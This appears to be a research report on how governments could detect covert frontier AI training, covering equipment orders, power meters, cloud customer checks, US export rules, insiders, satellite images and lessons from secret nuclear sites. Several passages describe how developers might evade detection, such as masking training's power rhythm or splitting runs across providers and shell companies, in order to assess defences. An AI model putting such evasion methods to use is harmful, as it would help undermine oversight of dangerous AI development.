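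*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. The hard part is recognising the relevant orders among the many lawful ones. *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* (Penrod, 2026) reports the growth in data centres' purchases described by Hubbell, an electrical equipment supplier.

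A turbine order may not name the eventual user of the electricity. Global Data Center Hub reports that the oil company Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed a contract to supply their electricity to Microsoft. The order book would have listed Chevron as the buyer at the time, and Chevron did not need a data centre customer to place the order.

*US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect supplies of transformers and other grid equipment to fall well behind demand as early as 2027. Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the gap, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026). A shortage makes it harder for a secret project to get equipment quickly, but it may also encourage more ordinary companies to order transformers before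 they have a site or a customer.

These signals are useful only for large projects that need new equipment. A developer who takes over an existing data centre may not need a new connection, and a 16-chip site could probably use a business's existing supply.

### What meters show once training begins

Meter data arrive later, because a meter can record the chips' power use only once the chips are running. The simple six-month check on monthly electricity use would be too slow to catch a 148-day training run like the one in the earlier example. A high load factor could stand out within a month or two, but some of the training would already be complete.

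More frequent power readings can help distinguish AI training from inference. During training, large groups of chips alternate between heavy calculation and lighter work such as exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that looks for this pattern in readings taken at least twice a second. On simulated data, the software detected at least 96% of training runs that an operator had declared as inference but made no other attempt to disguise. It wrongly flagged 1% of observations that contained only inference.

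Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only one worked. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the software still caught at least 87% of runs hidden this way over a full day. In small-scale tests, training with this method needed roughly two to nearly four times as much compute to reach the same result.

This is more encouraging than the earlier *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, in which Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to identify chips' activities from power use if a state was trying to hide them. But the newer results come from simulations, and the method needs a meter that the operator cannot tamper with. It would therefore be most useful at a declared data centre, where inspectors could install one. There, it could help a regulator catch a company hiding a training run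 on chips it already owns.

### Private power, closed grids and privacy

A site that generates its own electricity can avoid the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a weakness of power monitoring at any scale, and Parshall leaves off-grid power to future research. Large generators leave other traces, such as turbine orders, fuel deliveries and, in some countries, air permits. A factory with its own power plant may also have to report how much electricity it generates. If it diverted some of that power to AI chips, its manufacturing output or its sales of electricity to the grid would probably fall.

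Foreign grids are a more serious problem because Parshall's results apply only where inspectors can trust the readings from the grid and from customers' meters. A government running a secret project could withhold or alter those readings. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because they expect the data centres to be hard to detect. Under a treaty, a country could search its own grid for private violators, but its rivals would need another way to check that the government itself was complying.

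Privacy law can also prevent a domestic search of electricity data. California bars public utilities from disclosing detailed smart-meter data in most cases, according to EFF. In November 2025, a court ruled that Sacramento's utility had broken a state privacy law by sharing residents' data, and the court ended the data-sharing programme, according to Techdirt's *Victory! Court Ends Dragnet Electricity Surveillance Program In Sacramento*.

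A search for AI chips might avoid much of this problem by excluding homes, which Parshall considers very unlikely to house a site. In the United States, businesses have weaker constitutional protection against searches than homes do, and officials can sometimes inspect them with an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime. A regulator would still need the legal power to collect the data, and businesses might object because detailed readings could reveal their working hours and production.

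## What do cloud providers, financiers and insiders know?

A developer who rents computing power does not build a site, order transformers or buy chips. The cloud provider has already done so for its own lawful business, so satellite images and grid records may show nothing new when a secret customer starts renting. The main evidence is then in the provider's files. Banks and people working on a project may also know about it, sometimes before anyone has ordered a chip.

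Renting also shortens the warning. A developer who rented the 99,000 chips in the earlier example could start training as soon as it got them, so outsiders would have about five months of warning, plus any time between signing the contract and getting the chips.

### Know-your-customer checks

Know-your-customer rules require a seller or cloud provider to establish who its customer is. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government impose them on companies that rent out large amounts of AI compute. At the time, US cloud providers had no duty to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips.

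The scheme is modelled on banking. A provider would collect the customer's registration documents, tax number, address and directors' names. It would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. It would then check this information against government registers. The customer would have to say roughly what the computing power was for and whether it planned to sublet any.

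The provider would then report customers who matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim's warning signs include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for much more compute than developers of leading models typically use. Such a large request is the most direct sign of a frontier project, although a legitimate, ambitious new company would match it too.

The checks would apply only above a compute threshold, initially around the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Because providers bill by the chip-hour, they can work out a customer's total FLOP without seeing its code or data. Egan and Heim suggest automatic warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

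Chip-hours alone would give a late warning. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP and a customer used that much evenly over six months, the first warning would come after three months. But Egan and Heim expect providers to know sooner, because anyone who wants thousands of scarce chips usually has to reserve them and negotiate with a sales team. A regulator who learned of the contract could act before training began.

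It would also be easier to act, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government cannot take back an exported chip.

### The four roles of a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that cloud providers could play in regulation and assesses how feasible each is.

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
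|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects buildings, networks and customers' model weights | Adequate against opportunists, but not against well-resourced experts |
| Record keeper | Keeps files on customers and how much compute they use | High, since providers already collect much of this |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and whether their work matches what they declared | Likely for identity, type of work and amount of compute, but not for details such as the training data |
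| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off customers who break the rules | High for whole accounts, but not yet for individual models |

Record keeping and verification matter most for finding a secret project. The simplest record is the bill. A provider can multiply the number of chips a customer rents by their peak speed, the rental time and the share of peak speed that such work usually achieves. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak. Their figure looks high, since the H100's 16-bit speed gives a smaller number:

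10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 38,000 H100s

Either way, very few customers rent that many chips, so a regulator would have a short list to check.

A customer's bill gives only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because the customer may leave some chips idle or use them for several projects. Providers can get a closer estimate from power use, traffic between machines and counters inside the chips. The same data can help them tell what kind of work the customer is doing. Egan and Heim thought it was often hard to distinguish training from inference without looking at a customer's data, but a few months later Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could probably do it for very large jobs. They warned that the usage patterns that distinguish the two will change as algorithms do, and that some customers will try to disguise them.

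These checks work best when the provider is independent of the customer, but many leading AI companies have close financial ties to their providers, as Anthropic does to Amazon. Heim and colleagues point out that both sides then profit from rapid progress and have an unusually strong incentive to agree on false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny of providers and perhaps requiring them to hold licences. A company that trains a model in its own data centre has no outside provider to report it.

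### US rules from 2023 to 2026

For years the US government did not treat renting out computing power as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an advisory opinion that BIS, the export control agency, issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could therefore still rent the use of one located in another country.

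Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was a first attempt to find out who was using the chips. It required reports on large training runs and the location of very large clusters. It also required cloud providers to identify foreign customers who trained models using more than 10^26 FLOP and report them to the Commerce Department. In 2024 the department proposed detailed rules that would also have applied to foreign resellers of American cloud services.

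Heim and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order required American developers to report their own training runs but did not require their cloud providers to check the reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

Export controls then reintroduced customer checks. Under a January rule (Federal Register, 2026), some chips can be exported to China only if the buyer uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

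The broader rule was published and took effect on 19 November 2026, according to a law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives that day as the scheduled publication date and makes the rule effective on publication.

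The rule requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or transfer them abroad, if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to certain companies. It covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will decide applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, are exempt.

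Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), counted across a single data centre or several linked ones. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A cluster of 760 H100s running at half its peak speed could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about four months, but would need more than eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover any Chinese customer training a frontier model at a single foreign data centre.

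Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. A data centre that begins serving Chinese companies after receiving its chips needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies that meet reporting requirements.

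The new rule applies to much smaller amounts of computing power than the 2023 order, and the question of who will use the chips comes up before they arrive. But it is a narrower way of finding covert projects, because it is mainly about customers linked to China and other embargoed countries. A secret project by a company based in Europe would not need a licence on these grounds. The rule also concerns data centres outside the United States, so it would not help a regulator find an American company training in Virginia. It does not create a general duty to report large training runs. The exemption for recommender systems may cause trouble, since a provider would have to work out whether customers claiming the exemption were telling the truth.

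Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to the cloud because they thought it would reduce the market share of US providers and push China towards its own chips or other suppliers, where the United States would see less. The 2026 rule stops short of a ban, but cautious providers may treat it as one. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia told its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Turning such clients away would limit their access but leave the US government with fewer records of what they were doing.

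### Splitting one large job

Rules with a threshold give people a reason to stay just below it. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began breaking theirs into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring. In compute structuring, an AI developer similarly divides a training run among several providers or accounts so that no single part is large enough to report.

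If the developer moves from one provider to the next, each handles only a fraction of the total FLOP but still sees a very large number of chips at work. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total. If the developer uses several providers at once, each sees a lower rate too. If five providers each hosted a fifth of the 90-day run above, each would rent out about 7,600 H100s, for about $33 million at $2 per chip-hour. This would be a large order for any of them, but the computing each provided would be only a fifth of the reporting threshold.

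Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, examined possible forms of structuring and designed a method to detect them, based on assumptions about cloud providers' abilities that they consider realistic. They conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical", although future changes in AI workloads could defeat their method.

This conclusion depends on providers being able to recognise training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) argues that the defence "collapses" if customers can disguise training as other work. But the paper also describes a physical obstacle to disguise. In training, a chip first calculates the model's prediction (the forward pass) and then works out how to adjust the weights (the backward pass). The backward pass takes about twice as many operations and uses more energy.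 The customer controls only its own software, while the provider controls the machine and can measure it directly. A provider is therefore better placed than an inspector who has to rely on readings from the hardware's owner.

Better methods of distributed training (training one model across several sites) make splitting more practical. Older methods needed the chips to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet whose sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A provider could look at how much data a customer's machines exchange with outside addresses. According to the paper, this would probably be difficult unless providers share information, and customers could probably mask the pattern.

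Because cloud providers are competitors, Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict them from sharing customer information, and recommend official guidance or legal protection. They also mention private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. This would easily expose a developer who used the same name with both providers, but it would match two shell companies with the same hidden owner only if both providers had already identified that owner.

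### Ownership and payments

The hardest part of a customer check may be finding out who owns the company. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes one company that Nvidia counts among its "preferred partners" and another that was renamed after the US government blacklisted its Chinese parent. A seller who checked only their addresses would have taken both for American businesses.

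Blacklists have the same problem. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six affiliates in November 2026 over concerns about chips going to China. In 2025 the department wrote a rule to extend such controls automatically to affiliates of listed companies, but suspended it after about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. The remote access rule partly fills the gap because it depends on where the ultimate parent is based, whether or not that parent is listed.

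Egan and Heim hoped that a US register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Egan and Heim also suggested that government investigators do their own spot checks, which would be manageable because few customers need so much compute.

Banks may learn of a project even earlier than cloud providers do. A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs close to $6 billion, including the building, and a lender asked to finance one would want to know where it would be, who would supply it and how the borrower would repay the loan. If the developer in the 99,000-chip example had arranged a loan six months before construction began, the lender would have known about the project 28 months before the model was ready.

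Payments to suppliers come later but may be harder to explain away. A newly formed company with no products that pays for chillers, transformers and thousands of servers is probably building a data centre. Its bank could see all of these payments together, which no single supplier could.

Anti-money-laundering work shows how a government might use such information. US banks must identify their customers and the people who own them, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to FinCEN, a unit of the Treasury. FinCEN exchanges information with other members of an international network of 166 financial intelligence units. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Checks on cloud customers should cost far less, because few providers can host a frontier training run.

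Regulators did not enforce the banking rules' reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Cloud providers might likewise ignore customer checks if they were never fined.

Banks look mainly for criminal money and sanctioned people, and a covert AI project may involve neither. Only the project's purpose would be secret, and a lender has no reason to report a lawful data centre. Governments would have to tell banks what to look for, such as large purchases of AI servers by companies that had not declared a facility. Banks would still miss a project that a state funded from a secret budget or a large technology company funded with its own cash. They would also struggle to spot very small sites, since 16 H100s cost only about $500,000.

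### People who know about the project

People can reveal what the computers are for, which electricity bills and satellite images usually don't show. How early they could do so depends on their job.

| Person | Earliest point at which they could speak | What they would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Lender or investor | Before any large purchase | The budget and the stated purpose |
| Job candidate | Often before the chips arrive | The skills the project wants, perhaps its aim |
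| Builder or installer | During construction or installation | The location, size and equipment |
| Cloud salesperson | During contract talks | The number of chips, the declared use and who pays |
| Researcher | While preparing the training run | The real purpose and planned size of the model |

Large projects are harder to keep quiet. If each of 3,000 people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of speaking out in any year, the chance that at least one would do so within 18 months is about 99%:

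1 − 0.999^(3,000 × 1.5) ≈ 0.99

With 50 people it would be 7%. Nobody knows the true rate for a secret AI project, and people in the same team influence each other, so these numbers only show how much the size of the group matters. The 3,000 might be mostly builders, who could honestly believe they were working on an ordinary data centre, while the 50 might be the researchers, who know the most.

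Whistleblowers need legal protection to come forward, and in 2026 that protection is patchy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January, forbids frontier developers to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act, but it covers only employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks. It also applies only to developers that have at least begun training a model above 10^26 FLOP. An electrician at a new company still building its data centre would have to rely on general employment law. The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects people who work for contractors and suppliers, but building a data centre does not in itself breach the AI Act.

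Egan and Heim suggested paying cloud employees who report violations, as the United States pays for tips about money laundering. A reward could persuade someone to risk a well-paid job. It would be less likely to persuade people in a secret state project, who might face prison for revealing it and would probably have to leave the country to collect the money.

Secret nuclear projects have been disclosed both early and very late. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while it was still under construction. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave his account to a British newspaper in 1986, more than 20 years after the reactor there had started, and then spent 18 years in prison. An intelligence agency that recruits an informant inside a project does not have to wait for someone to go public. But the informant may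 be mistaken or lying, so the agency would want to check the account against images or purchase records before acting.

Recruitment can reveal a covert project even if everyone it hires stays silent. A frontier developer needs people who know how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together, and relatively few people have done this. If several of them left for an employer that nobody had heard of, their former colleagues would probably notice. This signal is weaker when a company or government moves people it already employs.

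Researchers who stop publishing may also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that work on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, more than three years before they tested one. Such a silence would be harder to interpret today, because AI companies already keep much of their best research private for commercial reasons. Gaps of several months between papers are also normal, so a short training run could finish before anyone noticed that the researchers had stopped publishing.

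## Which signals are most reliable, alone and together?

Records of chip production and sales come closest to being early, specific and hard to hide, because a frontier project needs large numbers of AI chips and few other customers do. No signal fully meets all three criteria. People inside a project can give the clearest evidence, but no one can count on them coming forward. The other signals mostly help to narrow a search or check a tip.

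### The signals ranked

The table ranks the signals for a country looking for a large undeclared site in another country whose government will not help. The ranking is a judgement, because nobody has tested the signals against one another.

| Rank | Signal | Earliest warning | Smallest facility it can catch | False alarms | Whose cooperation it needs | How hard it is to suppress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
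| 1 | Chip production and sales records | When the chips are made or sold | A few servers with a full registry; up to a million chips could escape public data | Moderate | Chipmakers, sellers and their governments | Hard for imported chips, easy for a state that makes its own |
| 2 | Insiders and informants | Before any large purchase | Any size, but small projects have few insiders | Few, but some are serious | Nobody's, apart from the insider's | Hard with thousands of workers, easier with a few dozen |
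| 3 | Satellite images | 4 to 28 months before the first computers run | About 10,000 H100-equivalents | Many in a blind search, few at a known site | Nobody's | Hard on open ground, easier in an existing building |
| 4 | Cloud providers' records | During contract talks | Roughly 1,000 chips | Few at frontier scale | The provider and its government | Easy for a developer with its own chips |
| 5 | Equipment orders and grid applications | One to three years before the chips run | Sites that need a new power supply | Very many | Suppliers and utilities | Moderately hard |
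| 6 | Loans and payments | Before construction | Hardware worth tens of millions of dollars | Many | Banks and their governments | Easy for a state, harder for a new company |
| 7 | Electricity use | Weeks after the chips start | 16 chips on their own meter | Many | The utility, and usually its government | Easy for a state or a site with its own power |
| 8 | Location reports from chips | When a chip moves or stops reporting | One chip | Many | The chipmaker and the chip's owner | Easy for an owner who refuses to report |

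Chip records rank first because most of the companies that hold them are outside the suspected country, but their results so far have been mediocre. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, public evidence covers less than half of the smuggled chips, and the rest would fill more than three clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Investigators had no registry or compulsory location checks, so better records should catch more. For chips that China makes itself, satellite images probably rank first.

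Insiders rank second because they can explain what a site is for. Many people could be sources. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted 287 people credited by OpenAI for work on GPT-4 and 1,254 credited by Google for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues warn that projects may need fewer people as AI takes over engineering work.

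Satellite images rank below insiders because they show little about what a site is for, but a government can collect them whenever it likes. Their main weakness is that analysts often need a lead to know where to look, and leads are scarcest in the places a rival would most want to search. In early 2025, Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters covered 43% of Meta's computing power but only about 2% of the Nvidia chips designed for sale in China.

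Cloud records would rank higher if every developer had to rent computing power. Equipment orders and loans can give the longest warning, but the buyers are usually ordinary companies, so this evidence justifies little more than continuing to watch a project.

Electricity data can catch very small sites, but they arrive late and the suspected government usually controls them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that using them requires a utility's cooperation, but Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, class this method among those a country can use alone, because spies could obtain the grid data. Stolen data might reveal a site that draws 100 MW, but it is hard to see how an agency could steal readings from millions of customers' meters.

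Location reports come last because they depend on the chip's owner. They would rank higher in a country whose authorities were willing to help. Cloud records and electricity use would rank near the top for a regulator looking for a private project in its own country, since it could order companies to hand over the data.

Koopmanschap and Barten mention sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals from a building. Someone has to place them nearby, so they can confirm a suspicion about a particular site but cannot be used to search a whole country. They might be especially useful for underground sites. Intercepting internet traffic is less promising, because the chips in a training cluster exchange most of their data inside the building.

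### How detection changes with size

Koopmanschap and Barten rated three physical methods at four sizes of facility, assuming that nobody is trying to hide it.

| H100-equivalents | Satellites | Aircraft | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Work | Work | Work |
| 10,000 | Work | Work | Partly work |
| 1,000 | Fail | Partly work | Partly work |
| 100 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are detectable if the developer does not conceal them, and that detection falls sharply below that size. If the developer does conceal a site, all three methods work only partly at 100,000 H100-equivalents and fail at 10,000. They think 100,000 would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000.

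The 10,000 figure is based on one open study, Clymer's test of software on satellite images. The largest site that the software missed drew only 3.2 MW, so the test shows nothing about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the software's true limit could be closer to 3,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

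At the bottom of the table, Parshall is more optimistic about electricity records, mainly because that study assumes investigators can read individual customers' meters.

A lower limit also means many more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, enough power for about 100 H100-equivalents. Both ranges count only buildings known to be data centres, and the first is probably too low because it misses many sites in China.

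Whether a limit of 10,000 H100s is low enough depends on how much training compute the rule allows. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need more than six years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, so a single site of that size could not keep up with today's frontier. But the same site could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in less than three days.

### Tracking chips or looking for buildings

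Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centres, mainly because developers can distribute training across many sites. A developer who needed 100,000 H100s could divide them among 20 sites, each with 5,000 chips drawing about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each site, and could afford the extra cost if splitting the run made training 30% more expensive.

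Better chips will make such sites smaller. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, a site that needed 6 MW could do the same work with about 1.5 MW three years later.

Searching for data centres would also find many that have nothing to do with AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote their report in 2024, other uses accounted for more than 80% of data centres' electricity. A treaty that opened every data centre above 5 MW to inspectors would cover some that run governments' classified networks, which could make the treaty much harder to agree. Chip production, by contrast, involves fewer than 20 factories.

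The argument for tracking chips is strongest for new ones. To find chips that went missing before tracking began, a government may have to look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement brought all new chips under control, governments would need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement began. They also think this search is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as the compute threshold falls.

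How many chips would escape tracking is uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post, describes an agreement between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly from manufacturers' customer records. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count. Their own estimate, based on public data, leaves about a million chips unaccounted for.

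The AI Futures Project thinks its agreement could survive a leak of that size, because it calculates that a country would need more than a decade to turn 1.5% of the chips into a decisive advantage. Someone who worries about any model above 10^24 FLOP could not accept such a leak, because 300,000 chips are far more than such a model needs. People therefore disagree about detection partly because they disagree about how much hidden computing power the world can tolerate.

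### The case for several layers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, to avoid depending on any one method. Each layer should eventually be able to check compliance by itself. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that sample the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies.

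Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, public information and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements. They think a determined state could get around them even if inspectors used them well. For the six main layers, they could describe a plausible defence against every trick they identified. But most of the hardware does not exist yet, and they expect states could defeat the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner.

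Baker and colleagues' view is closer to Scher and Thiergart's than it first appears. Most of the hardware in the six layers checks what chips are doing at known data centres. To deal with undeclared data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction, or making hardware that refuses to run forbidden work. Both ideas begin with control of chip production. Scher and Thiergart would monitor data centre construction as well as chips, and they expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. They also accept that watching data centres may be enough for domestic regulation.

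Extra layers help only if they cover the route a developer would take. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheating state will choose the violation least likely to be detected. If inspectors had four ways to check declared data centres and one poor way to find undeclared ones, a fifth check on the declared sites would add very little.

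### What agreement between signals is worth

Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, because one method may catch what another misses.

Suppose the world has 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, the upper end of the range above, and exactly one is a secret frontier project. A signal flags the secret site 95% of the time and wrongly flags each innocent site 5% of the time. On average, it will flag about 66 innocent sites, so the chance that any flagged site is the secret one is:

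0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1,324 × 0.05) ≈ 1.4%

If other signals are equally accurate and completely independent, each one that agrees multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19.

| Rule for flagging a site | Innocent sites flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged site is the secret one | Chance of flagging the secret site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 66 | 1.4% | 95% |
| Two signals agree | 3.3 | 21% | 90% |
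| Three signals agree | 0.17 | 84% | 86% |
| At least two of three agree | 9.6 | 9% | 99% |

Requiring all three signals gives the most convincing evidence but misses the secret site about one time in seven. A government that can inspect suspected sites would do better to accept any two of the three. It would have about ten innocent sites to visit and would almost certainly find the secret one. A government considering a military strike should want much stronger evidence, since even with all three signals, it would have about a one in six chance of hitting the wrong building.

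### Why real signals overlap

These figures are too optimistic because real signals are often wrong in the same cases. Satellite images, thermal images and electricity records all rely on computers using a lot of power and giving off heat. A bitcoin mine also does both, so it could cause a false alarm in all three.

Suppose that 1% of the innocent sites, or about 13, always trigger all three signals, and that each signal still wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites overall. The chance that a site flagged by all three signals is the secret one then falls from 84% to about 6%, which removes most of the benefit of combining them.

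Koopmanschap and Barten call visual evidence and electricity data independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. This is a good reason to use both, but they rate both signals as weaker for smaller sites. A site with 100 H100-equivalents is likely to escape both because it is so small.

Signals can also depend on each other. The Federation of American Scientists describes satellite imagery as a further layer of independent information that can support existing lists of data centres. An image can show whether a listed site exists and how far construction has got. But if analysts use the list to decide where to look, the images will miss the same sites as the list.

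A government hiding a project can suppress several signals at once, since it may control the utility, the permit office and the local press. If concealment cut each signal's chance of flagging the site from 95% to 50%, all three would flag it only one time in eight, even if they were otherwise independent.

Hiding a data centre from one method of detection sometimes makes it easier to detect by another. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which would be invisible to satellites. Few companies know how to build one, so the developer would probably have to involve outsiders, who could reveal the project. Other unusual buildings would also tend to cost more and require more people than an ordinary data centre.

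Signals are most useful together when they have different causes. A bitcoin mine may use as much power as an AI site, but its operator has no reason to buy H100s or hire people who train language models. A missing shipment of chips, a building with unexplained cooling and a group of researchers leaving for an unknown employer would together be much stronger evidence than three measurements of heat from the same building.

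### How outsiders found secret nuclear sites

Three secret nuclear sites give some idea of how this works in practice: Iran's uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and Syria's reactor at Al Kibar. The dates below are approximate, and some of the evidence is still secret.

| Site | Construction began | Outsiders knew its purpose | Time taken | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 2001 | Second half of 2002 | One to two years | In public, a statement by an Iranian opposition group |
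| Fordow | 2006 or 2007 | By 2009 | Up to three years | Western intelligence, with few details published |
| Al Kibar | 2001 | Spring 2007 | About six years | Intelligence about Syria's dealings with North Korea |

American agencies had reportedly been watching Natanz before the opposition group's announcement. In December 2002 a research group in Washington published satellite images of the site and identified it as a probable enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors arrived in February 2003, a few months before Iran first tested a centrifuge there with uranium gas.

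Iran told the IAEA about its Fordow enrichment plant in September 2009. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they knew about it, and American officials said they had been watching it for several years. The plant began enriching uranium about two years later. Officials published too little to show whether an informant, an intercepted message or an image first alerted them to it.

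A satellite image alone may reveal little about what a building is for. American analysts had noticed the building at Al Kibar in Syria in satellite pictures but could not tell its purpose, partly because Syria had disguised its shape. In 2007, photographs from inside, which Israeli agents had reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer, showed that it was a nuclear reactor. Israel bombed it that September, when American officials believed it was nearly ready to operate.

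In all three cases, outsiders learned the site's purpose before it was operating. National agencies or people with inside knowledge seem to have mattered more than routine inspections, and images helped to locate a site or confirm a report. This fits Baker and colleagues' broader observation that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

The time detection took is less encouraging for AI. In the earlier example of a 99,000-chip project that breaks ground in January 2027, the model is ready in late October 2028. The opposition group revealed Natanz between about 8 and 20 months after construction began, depending on when in 2001 the work started. The same delay would leave 14 months of warning at best and less than 2 months at worst. If detection took as long as it did for Al Kibar, the model would be four years old by the time the project was found.

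These examples also leave out sites that nobody found in time. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that inspectors largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme until 1991. Iran began working on centrifuges in the mid-1980s, about 17 years before the Natanz plant became publicly known, and this early research needed much less space and equipment than the plant. Allison and Herzog find that detection has tended to improve in bursts after crises. For example, Iraq's programme led to an agreement that gave inspectors wider powers in countries that accepted it.

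American intelligence agencies later raised a damaging false alarm about Iraq by misjudging the purpose of real purchases. Before the 2003 invasion, most of them believed that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for enriching uranium, although experts at the Department of Energy disagreed. Investigators concluded after the war that the tubes were for rockets.

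## When does detecting new computing power fail?

Detecting new computing power fails when a developer needs too little of it to stand out, spreads it across many sites, already owns enough, or improves a model without a large training run. Existing computing power is the most serious problem today, because a large AI company or a state with its own data centres may not need to acquire any more. Falling compute requirements will matter more over the next few years, especially if the aim is to stop covert developers from reaching a fixed level of capability.

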